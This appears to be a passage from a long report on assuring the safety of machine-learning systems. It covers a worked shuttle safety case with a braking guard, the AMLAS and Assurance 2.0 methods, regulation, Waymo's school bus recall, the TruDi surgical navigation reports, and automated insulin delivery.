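| The guard fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands | 37,000 staged demands without a failure, and a proof of the guard's code | The staged demands may not resemble real ones |
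| The shuttle can always stop within 15 m | Brake tests on dry and wet roads | Wet leaves |
| A sudden stop doesn't cause a severe collision | A survey of the route, and tests with a lorry behind | Someone changes the route after the survey |

The argument multiplies the first two rates to get one collision per 10 million km. This estimate is valid only if the guard handles the AI's real mistakes as well as it handles the staged ones.

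A reviewer asks how the team prepared for the staged demands and learns that they washed the cameras every morning. The tests therefore left out a problem included in the risk budget. Dirt on the camera that the guard shares with the AI makes the guard miss one demand in a hundred. The claim is false, even though the test results are genuine and the proof is correct.

The team gives the guard a lidar with its own connection to the brakes, so that either the lidar or the cameras can trigger them. A rule that staff must keep the cameras clean would have made the case depend on nobody forgetting. The team then stages 3,000 more demands with dirty cameras, which takes 100 hours, and the guard handles them all. By the zero-failure rule, this rules out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 for those demands.

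The 37,000 earlier tests still count for clean cameras, because a sensor that can only add braking won't make the guard miss more. They rule out rates above about 1 in 12,300. The guard's overall failure rate is therefore at most

0.99 / 12,300 + 0.01 / 1,000 ≈ 0.9 in 10,000

The repaired claim passes, but it leaves only a tenth of the collision allowance for failed brakes and badly timed stops. A strict reviewer would ask for more tests, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong. The claim also holds only while dirt causes no more than about 2% of dangerous commands, so the operator has to keep measuring that share. Because the lidar will cause some needless stops, the team also has to collect new evidence for the sub-claim about sudden stops.

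### What AMLAS asks for at each stage

The table of sub-claims includes little about how the team built the network. The best-known method for that part of the case is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each with its own part of the argument.

| Stage | What the developers have to show | Example for the shuttle |
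|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which safety requirements fall to the learned component, given the rest of the system | The network must report anyone in the shuttle's path early enough for it to stop |
| 2. Requirements | How those become measurable targets for performance and robustness | At most 1 in 10,000 "not a person" ratings is wrong |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The pictures come from the shuttle's camera height and include wheelchair users at night |
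| 4. Learning | Why they chose this model and these settings | A log explains why the team accepted more false alarms to get fewer misses |
| 5. Verification | That independent checks covered every requirement | Testers use pictures that the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | That the system still meets its safety requirements with the network installed | The total delay stays within 0.5 s when the processor is busy |

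The data stage is the most laborious. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a network has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems can't cover everything, but the development team has to list the gaps and explain why each is tolerable. They also cite a model for detecting kidney failure that looked very accurate although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male.

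Developers must not see the verification data, because they could then train the network to handle those particular images without fixing the general weakness the images reveal. Hawkins and colleagues want testers to look for realistic conditions that make the model fail, including rare combinations such as fog, ice and an oncoming car in the wrong lane.

AMLAS takes the tolerable risk as an input, so following it doesn't guarantee a good enough component. One of its example requirements is that a network identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The shuttle's budget allows one wrong rating in 10,000, so a team could meet that requirement, document all six stages perfectly, and still have a detector far too inaccurate for the shuttle. The method also covers only the learned component, and mainly models that stop learning before release. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's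 *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, the York group has since added SACE, an eight-stage process for the whole system and its surroundings.

*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a published safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. It shows how much work AMLAS involves, since the process yields 34 items of evidence for one component.

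### Assurance 2.0 and the BIG argument

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a stricter way of arguing called Assurance 2.0. A safety case often says that several sub-claims "support" a larger one, which lets the reader assume that they are sufficient. In Assurance 2.0, the sub-claims should make the larger claim certain, and the writer has to state and justify any extra condition this requires. For the shuttle, multiplying the rates would require an explicit claim about how the guard performs on the AI's real mistakes, which would have made the dirty camera easier to spot.

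Assurance 2.0 also makes doubts, called "defeaters", part of the safety case. Each one stays in the case until the team refutes it, repairs the design or accepts what remains as a small residual risk. Evidence counts according to how much more likely it is if the claim is true than if it is false. With washed cameras, the guard would have passed its 37,000 tests whether or not it could cope with dirt, so the tests are no evidence that it can.

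*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025), also from York, calls for safety cases that are balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case covers fairness, privacy and other ethical matters as well as physical safety, an integrated one connects them to the engineering, and a grounded one follows established safety practice. Checking fairness reveals problems that an average hides. If 1% of the people on the shuttle's route use wheelchairs and the network misses them ten times as often as others, its overall miss rate is only 9% higher than its rate for everyone else. The shuttle might still meet its collision target while exposing wheelchair users to ten times the risk.

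### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Nancy Leveson has objected since at least 2011 that a team trying to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers look for ways it could be dangerous. Defenders reply that a good case does this, since each doubt has to appear beside its claim. That's reasonable, but a team that wants to finish can write down weak doubts and refute them. The shuttle's reviewer found the dirty camera because she asked how the tests were done, a question the layout of the case could encourage but not guarantee.

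Another complaint is that safety cases become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and focusing them on the main risks.

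Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is thin. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people, and serious leaks later became rarer. But the industry's equipment, management and regulator also changed in the same period, so nobody can say how much safety cases contributed. Commercial aviation reached its very low accident rate mostly through detailed, prescriptive standards. Supporters of safety cases can fairly answer that such standards draw on decades of experience with similar machines, which nobody yet has with learned components.

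Research on the quality of safety cases is mostly discouraging. Greenwell and colleagues (2006) surveyed real safety arguments and found enough faulty reasoning to classify it by type. Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined proposed ways of calculating a numerical confidence for a whole argument and found that they could give implausible results. Proponents of these methods had usually offered one worked example rather than an experiment. This should worry people outside engineering too, because the use of safety cases is spreading quickly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces how developers of the most capable AI models adopted them from safety-critical industries, and notes that the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

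A safety case is probably still worth writing, because without one, a new kind of system often has only test reports with no stated conclusion. But a finished case alone should not count as evidence that the system is safe.

### What standards and EU law require

IEC 61508, the general standard that defines the safety integrity levels (SILs), calls for a hazard analysis, documented work throughout the system's life, independent assessment, and an analysis of every modification's effects. It isn't a law, but regulators often use it as a measure of good practice. The 2010 edition contains very little on AI. It recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and doesn't cover how to assure a trained network.

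A technical report from ISO and IEC, TR 5469 (2024), starts to fill the gap. It contains advice but no requirements, which a follow-up, TS 22440, is meant to supply. The report sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety. The shuttle's planner isn't part of the safety function, but it affects how often the guard must act. A neural network inside the guard would be part of the safety function and would need much stronger evidence. The report also classifies AI technology by whether existing standards can cover it fully, partly with extra measures, or not at all.

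The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines such as factory robots, but not road vehicles. An outside body, not the manufacturer, must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The wording is unclear about whether this includes networks that stop learning before sale. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The regulation also requires machines to record which versions of safety software have been installed and to keep that record for five years.

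The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have risk management, suitable data, automatic logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, which include safety components in road traffic management and in electricity, gas and water supply. For AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. Cars, trains and aircraft mostly fall under their own approval laws instead, as would the shuttle.

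Once these duties apply, a provider has to monitor its system in use and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider described the change in the original assessment. American medical regulators treat planned updates similarly.

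### What to watch once the shuttle is in service

If a fleet drives 20,000 km a day and has severe collisions at its limit of one per 10 million km, it will have one every 500 days on average. An operator that waits for collisions will learn far too late that something has changed, so it has to monitor events that happen more often.

| What to record | What it tests | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands that the guard caught, by weather and light | The AI's error rate | More than 35 in a day: return to the previous software |
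| Demands that the guard missed | The guard's failure rate | One: restrict the shuttles until engineers find the cause. Two in a month: withdraw the fleet |
| Share of dangerous commands that dirt caused | The repaired claim about the guard | More than 2 in 100: clean the cameras and stage more tests |
| Braking achieved, compared with braking commanded | The stopping distance | A shortfall on a dry road: send that shuttle to the workshop |
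| Sensor disagreements, by place | The operating domain | A cluster at one spot: close that stretch |
| The slowest operator responses | The staffing plan | Later than the last time to decide: run fewer shuttles |

The daily limit is 35 because a fleet that just meets its requirement averages 20 dangerous commands a day and would exceed 35 by chance only about once in three or four years. If the true rate doubles, the count will exceed 35 on about three days in four. If the rate rises by only a quarter, the count will exceed 35 on one day in 45, so the operator should also set a limit for the weekly total, which would reveal a small rise sooner.

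The guard must act about 600 times a month. If its failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 demands, there is a 6% chance of one miss in a month and less than a 0.2% chance of two, so two misses in a month are strong evidence that the claim is false. The guard can't report a danger it never detected, so someone has to check the recordings for people who came within the stopping distance while the brakes stayed off.

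The operator should fix these limits before release. Once the shuttles carry passengers, every withdrawal costs money and upsets customers, and it's easy to explain away a bad week. The operator should also set a rule for returning to service that states how much evidence is needed that the repair works. In an account published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo says it restricted freeway driving in 2026 after a number of events. It began to update its software on 16 June and to resume freeway trips on 25 June. In November California barred its cars from freeways after they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Nine days is a short time to show that a rare fault has gone, though the later incidents may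 have had a different cause.

An incident report should let an outsider reconstruct what happened. For the shuttle, it should include the software version, the raw sensor data, the network's output, the planner's commands, the guard's actions, and what any operator saw and answered. Near misses should be reported too, because many problems go unreported when rules require reports only after crashes.

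### What an update does to the evidence

According to Lee and colleagues, the justification for a traditionally engineered design is largely settled once engineers have validated it, and remains so until the next change. AI software, by contrast, may change every few weeks. When an operator relies on another company's model, the supplier may alter it without notice, leaving a safety case that describes a system no longer in use. The shuttle's operator should insist on a fixed version that only the operator can replace.

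An update doesn't invalidate everything.

| Change to the shuttle | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Calibration, error margins, the count of dangerous commands | Brake tests, the proof of the guard's code |
| New version of the guard's code | The proof and the staged demands | Brake tests, scores for the network |
| Different camera | Calibration, time-stamp checks, tests for failures that camera and lidar share | Brake tests, the proof of the guard's code |
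| Extra street on the route | The route survey, and the argument that the data match the streets | Brake tests, the proof of the guard's code |
| New operator screen | Response times, tests with wrong advice | Everything about automatic braking |

Staged tests of the guard are harder to reuse after the network is retrained. The guard's code doesn't change, but the 37,000 staged demands copied the old network's mistakes, and the new network may make different ones. The team has to look at a sample of the new mistakes before it can reuse those tests.

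Mileage driven on one software version is weak evidence for the next. Even if the team starts with 90% confidence that the new version meets the stricter goal in the Bayesian calculation, it still needs 7.5 million km without a severe collision. The fleet covers about 600,000 km a month, so with monthly updates no version would reach that distance. The safety case therefore has to rest on quantities that the team can measure again quickly. If five of the 100 shuttles receive the new version first, they cover 30,000 km in a month, enough to repeat the count of dangerous commands. The other 95 keep the old version in the meantime, and the team can switch the five back to it.

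Before that, the team runs regression tests, which check that the new version still does what the old one did. The team replays every past failure and near miss, along with the scenarios from the hazard analysis, and compares the two versions case by case, because an overall score can hide dangerous new failures. A version that corrects failures in 50 situations and introduces failures in five others will score better than before, even if one of the new failures is not detecting a child behind a parked car.

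### Safety cases that change with the data

A continuously updated safety case connects its claims to live measurements. When dirt causes more than 2 in 100 of the shuttle's dangerous commands, software marks the claim about the guard as doubtful and alerts the people who can restrict the fleet. Lee and colleagues propose tools for building, checking and storing such cases. Their example is a system that evaluates bids for government contracts, so it provides little evidence about machines that can injure people.

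CUBICS, the method that Herd and colleagues used to show how badly a detector performs in fog, supplies the arithmetic for one kind of claim. From the r successes and s failures on record for one situation, such as fog at dawn, it calculates

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With 5 people detected and 17 missed in fog, belief is 21%, disbelief 71% and uncertainty 8%. The estimated detection rate is belief plus half the uncertainty, or 25%. Engineers who start out more pessimistic or optimistic can count a smaller or larger share of the uncertainty. Raising that share from 10% to 90% increases the estimate from 22% to 28% in fog, but makes almost no difference in clear daylight, where the data include 4,242 people.

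New evidence can come from running the AI without control of the vehicle, or with a guard around it. If the system estimates an 80% probability of rain when the detector misses a person, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a miss to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues first tested this on a simulated component with a known failure rate in each of eight situations. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had settled close to the true rates but were less certain for the rare situations. On real driving images, they combined the separate records into one overall figure for detecting people. This figure was 65%, the same as a simple average, but its uncertainty was 21 times as large because it included uncertainty about the rare situations and how often they occur. An assessor who saw only the simple average would therefore overestimate how much the team knew.

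The evaluation of CUBICS tested one detector on an existing set of images, not on vehicles in service. CUBICS also counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one directly in front of the car. The number of situations doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions make 1,024.

The method's most serious limitation for continuous assurance is that it never gives old data less weight. Suppose the shuttle's network has detected 9,900 of 10,000 people at night. The town then changes its street lamps, and the network misses 20 of the next 100 people. The running estimate falls only from 99.0% to 98.8%, although the network now detects just 80%, and the stated uncertainty shrinks slightly. Herd and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest discounting older evidence in future work. Until the method does this, the team should start a new record after every update or known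 change in the surroundings, and compare recent results with older ones to catch unannounced changes.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped but drove on too early. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this behaviour before. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they moved off.

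Regression tests are meant to find this kind of fault. The engineers had changed a different part of the software, so a team that retested only that part could easily have missed the effect on school buses. The earlier evidence that the cars waited for them was no longer valid for the new release.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, within about a week of the software's broad release. According to NHTSA, one car drove around the front of a bus near children getting off. The regulator opened an investigation in October after a media report. Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November and declared the installation complete on 17 November. In December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles, reporting 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It said it had validated the fix, but the report doesn't describe the tests. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models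 after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer said he believed the cars now did better than human drivers.

The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. It had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the incidents happened in November after Waymo said it had made updates. The district's letter is dated 20 November, so some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. A delayed fix can't explain an incident on 1 December. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports that the district's police chief said this incident showed the changes had not solved the problem.

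On 9 November 2026 NHTSA said it had opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the remedy was supposed to be complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

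Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query came almost a year later. The fleet was also growing, so the cars drove at least five times as far after the fix as they had with the fault. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if the rate per mile had dropped considerably. But Waymo's reply is weak evidence too, because schools close for the summer and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

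The later incidents may not share one cause either. In January 2026, a car stopped for a school bus and asked for help, and a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. A correction to the prediction software wouldn't have prevented the agent's mistake. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA wants to identify what led to the incidents that occurred after the remedy.

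Waymo's claim that its cars are better than human drivers is also different from a claim that they wait for school buses. Five other vehicles passed the bus in January, so beating human drivers may be a low standard. Waymo could make both claims testable by publishing, for each software version, how many stopped school buses its cars have met since 17 November 2025 and how many they passed.

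## Medicine: failures and approval

Medical regulators publish incident reports and recalls but rarely how often people used a device, so it is difficult for outsiders to work out how often devices fail, as it was with Waymo's school bus incidents. How an error reaches the patient and the chance of stopping it also vary by type of device.

| What the device does | Examples | How an error causes harm | What can still prevent it |
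|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the body | Insulin pumps, ventilators, surgical robots | The machine delivers the wrong dose, pressure or movement | Dose limits, interlocks, an alarm that someone hears in time |
| Guides a hand | Surgical navigation | The surgeon cuts where the screen shows safe tissue | The surgeon's own view and knowledge of anatomy |
| Only informs | Heart monitors, software that marks possible tumours on scans | A doctor misses a disease, or treats one that isn't there | A second reader, more tests, and often days in which to do them |

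The Therac-25 belongs in the first row. Most surgical robots fall between the first two rows, because they copy the movements of a surgeon's hands. A surgeon using navigation can in principle ignore the screen, but surgeons use navigation largely because they can't see behind the bone. Devices that only provide information leave more time to check their output, though automation bias makes that check less effective.

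A correct result can also fail to reach the doctor. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) describes at least 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event, and it attributed some of the others to data display problems. If so, the algorithm was right in those cases, but its result doesn't help the patient if the doctor never sees it.

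### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where the tip of an instrument is inside a patient's head. According to clearance documents reproduced by Innolitics, a consultancy, a pad creates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. Software calculates the tip's position from the current and draws it on a scan taken before the operation. A tracker on the forehead corrects for head movement. If the software locates the tip perfectly but aligns the scan 3 mm too far to the left, the surgeon sees the tip 3 mm away from its true position in the patient's head.

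In September 2021 Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The new software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

By then, TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events since the change. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in cases where the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

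Both stroke patients have sued. One suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not verify them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi was in use during an operation where something went wrong. It says "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any injury.

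The counts alone don't show whether problems became more common per operation. Eight reports in three years and 100 in four mean that reports arrived about nine times as fast after the change. If surgeons also used TruDi about nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation stayed the same. The FDA's reports don't include the number of operations. They are often incomplete, several can describe one incident, and news of a lawsuit can prompt more of them.

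People also suffer these injuries in operations without AI. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2012) studied 62,823 American sinus operations and found leaks of spinal fluid in 0.17%. At that rate, 10,000 operations would produce 17 leaks regardless of the navigation software. Comparing TruDi with its competitors is also difficult without knowing how often surgeons use it. The unofficial tally *TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)* lists 1,199 malfunction reports for all devices in TruDi's category, so TruDi may account for very roughly 8% of them. That share would be alarming if surgeons used TruDi in 1% of navigated operations, but reassuring if they used it in 30%.

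Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) counted 10,624 reports to the FDA about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths. The yearly totals rose steeply, but injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly constant, so the rise in reports is not evidence that operations became more dangerous.

Integra's statement doesn't settle the matter either, because TruDi has shown surgeons wrong positions. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a software version that displayed the tip of one scraping instrument, a curette, in the wrong place. It lists spinal fluid leaks and damage to the skull base among the possible results, and gives the cause as "Software Design Change". The recall covered 141 units. RegDataLab (2025) lists a second recall of 1,198 adapters that may make the system less accurate than specified when used with certain versions of the forehead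 tracker.

Neither notice identifies AI as the cause. Magnetic tracking calculates the tip's position, while Acclarent described the AI as identifying anatomy and planning paths, so the AI may not have contributed to a misplaced tip. But a surgeon misled by a wrong outline of an artery could easily file the same kind of report. Navigation software can also produce location errors when nobody suspects AI. Medtronic recalled software on 2,109 StealthStation systems in the United States because it could move a surgical plan to the wrong location, according to FDA's *Medtronic Navigation Inc. Recalls StealthStation S8 Application Version 2.0 and 2.0.1*. Nobody had reported an injury.

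To find out whether TruDi's AI hurt anyone, investigators would need a log of each operation that recorded the software version, the alignment error, the displayed position of the instrument tip and whatever the AI had drawn. They could then compare the log with scans taken after the injury and replay the case with the AI switched off. They would also need the number of operations performed with each software version.

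### What the recall studies found

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for the 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, of which 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. Seventy-nine of the recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared in the same way.

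That comparison group comes from an earlier study of devices from 2008 to 2017, so the researchers did not match AI devices with similar products of the same age. Age matters a lot because a device that went on sale ten months ago can only have early recalls, and the FDA's list of AI devices has doubled since 2022. The same study has a better measure that allows for the time each device has been on sale. It found that 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, and another 3.1% had their first one in the following two years. The yearly risk was therefore about twice as high in the first year, but whether the first year is riskier for AI devices than for other devices remains open.

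The headline figure also doesn't measure how often AI devices are recalled overall. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reports 162 recalls for 878 AI devices and 43,100 for 167,864 devices of all kinds. That is 0.18 recalls per AI device and 0.26 per device overall, though many of the AI devices are newer and have had less time to fail. Software caused 46% of the AI recalls and 9% of all recalls. Products made mostly of software would have a higher share of software-related recalls even if their learned parts worked perfectly.

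The studies differ on whether clinically tested devices are less likely to be recalled. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar gap in the raw figures, with recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But after adjusting for other differences, they estimated a typical device's risk of recall in its first year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely.

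Hardware made a clearer difference to recall rates. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment (29 of 239), compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone (14 of 664). More can go wrong where software connects to sensors and motors, although equipment also has batteries and cables that fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

All these studies count recalls, not injuries. A company that looks hard for faults will recall more products than one that doesn't. Lee and colleagues also left out software fixes that companies didn't label as recalls.

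### Insulin delivery as a closed loop

Automated insulin delivery has a longer record than most AI devices and has been tested in randomised trials. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). Too much insulin can make them unconscious or kill them, sometimes within hours, and too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin reports glucose about every five minutes, software calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Most of these systems use conventional control formulas rather than neural networks, but a learned controller would depend on the same sensor and pump.

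The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose by roughly five to ten minutes. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the lag is ten minutes, the sensor still reads 90 when blood glucose reaches 70. Insulin delivered under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours, so switching off the pump doesn't stop the fall.

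The controller therefore has to keep track of insulin that it has already given. A simple rule is

dose = (reading − target) / sensitivity − insulin still active

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the target is 110 mg/dL, and no earlier insulin is active. At a reading of 250, the rule gives (250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units. If the sensor is wrong and the true value is 150, that dose would lower the user's glucose by 140 mg/dL, to 10 mg/dL, which could easily be fatal.

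**Dose limits.** Control-IQ, a widely used controller from the company Tandem, gives only 60% of the calculated correction, and at most once an hour. In the example, it gives 1.68 units, and the user's glucose drops to 66 mg/dL, which is slightly low, instead of to a nearly fatal level. However, the limits also slow correction when glucose really is high.

Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and stops the background insulin if the prediction is below 70. A false low reading, which can happen when someone sleeps on the sensor, cuts off insulin that the user needs. Pump users normally have no long-acting insulin in reserve, so a few hours without delivery can lead to ketoacidosis. Neither continuing nor stopping insulin is safe indefinitely. If readings stop for 20 minutes, the pump returns to a background rate set by the user and doctor, much like the fallback in a Simplex design.

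**Alerts.** The user still has to announce meals, eat sugar when glucose is low and replace a blocked tube. Many users get alerts on their phones. In February 2025 the FDA warned that phone settings, software updates and newly connected headphones had kept users from receiving or hearing alerts.

The trials show a substantial benefit. Brown and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without automatic control. Over six months, time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. In children aged two to five, Wadwa and colleagues (2023) found a difference of about 12 percentage points.

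Nobody in Brown's trial had severe low blood sugar, and one Control-IQ user had ketoacidosis after a fault in the tubing. But 112 people using the system for half a year adds up to only 56 years of use. By the zero-failure rule, having no severe lows in that time rules out only rates above about one per 19 years of use. Rare faults appear after sale, as the faults behind these recalls did.

| Recall | Part of the loop | Fault | Scale and reports |
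|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic MiniMed 600 pumps, 2019 | Actuator | A ring that holds the insulin cartridge could break, giving too much or too little insulin | 322,005 pumps; 2,175 injuries and one death |
| Tandem t:connect iPhone app, 2024 | Phone link | The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery | 85,863 users' apps; 224 injuries |
| Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, 2025 | Sensor | Some sensors gave false low readings | About 3 million sensors in the US; 736 serious events and seven deaths worldwide |

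These harms come from reports with the same weaknesses as the TruDi reports, and many people used the pumps and sensors without automatic dosing. Still, each fault was outside the dosing formula. Insulet's Omnipod 5 app for Android phones also had a fault outside the formula, which the company corrected in 2023. If a user changed a dose and typed the decimal point first, the app could drop the decimal point, turning ".5" units into 5. The pump would then follow the app's command and deliver ten times the intended dose.

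### What the FDA asks for

American law sorts devices into three classes by risk, with three main routes to market.

- **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the law, is the usual route for AI. The maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.
- **De Novo classification** is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk. Later products can cite it in a 510(k).
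- **Premarket approval** is for the highest class. The maker has to show directly that the device is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials.

The FDA cleared TruDi on the basis of equivalence in January 2020, before the device had AI. In simulated use, its average error was 1.1 mm, compared with 0.63 mm for its predecessor and 1.79 mm for a competitor's device. The FDA accepted that the differences raised no new safety questions. The evidence came from bench tests and cadavers, not patients.

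Comparison with an older product works reasonably well for a new cable or a slightly different magnet, but badly if the older product has no learned component, because its history contains no information about how such components fail. Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers of AI devices cite predecessors without AI. Reuters also reports that FDA rules don't require makers to test most AI devices on patients.

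Software can also change a good deal under one clearance, because the maker first decides whether a change is significant enough to need a new application. The FDA's record of the curette recall lists software version 2.3.1 under the 2020 clearance, which was for version 2.0. When Acclarent applied for clearance of version 3 in 2023, the FDA took 28 days to decide, according to *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*. The FDA used a short procedure for changes to a maker's own device.

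A **predetermined change control plan** lets the FDA approve future updates in advance. Congress authorised such plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their risks and benefits. For example, a company that sells a network for outlining arteries for surgeons might plan to retrain it on new scans. The plan might let the company release the new version only if it misses no more artery than the old one on 500 unseen scans from ten hospitals, with separate results for each type of scanner. If the FDA had cleared the network only for adults, the plan couldn't cover a new use such as operations on children.

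Such a plan suits machine-learning software better than a new application for every update. But the FDA agrees to the test before anyone has seen the new model, so a gap in the test affects every later version. If the 500 scans include nobody with an unusually placed artery, each update can perform worse for those patients and still pass. According to the version 3 record, TruDi had no such plan.

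In January 2025, the FDA published broader draft guidance covering the whole life of an AI device. It recommends that makers describe their training and test data, report performance for different groups of patients, explain what users will see, and plan how to monitor the device after sale. It was still a draft at the start of 2026, so anyone preparing an application should check for a final version, though even final guidance doesn't bind makers.

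After a device is sold, its manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients. Manufacturers can report some malfunctions in grouped summaries instead of separate reports, which saves work but can remove details an investigator needs. Ren and colleagues count 552 of their 903 AI devices as eligible for summary reporting.

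After receiving about 56,000 reports on infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009, the FDA asked pump makers to include a safety case in their applications. A pump developer argues in MedTech Spectrum's *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms* that clinical AI needs safety cases too. The article draws on experience rather than data, and safety cases have the weaknesses described earlier.

### How the EU rules differ

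The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires each maker to show that its device is safe and performs as claimed. A notified body, an organisation designated by a member state and paid by the maker, checks the evidence for all but the lowest-risk products.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Usual evidence for an AI device | Comparison with a device already on sale | A clinical evaluation of the device itself, which may use data from equivalent ones |
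| Automated insulin delivery | Dosing software like Control-IQ is in the middle class, with special conditions | Closed-loop systems are in the highest class |
| Updates | New application for significant changes, unless a change control plan covers them | The notified body must approve significant changes |
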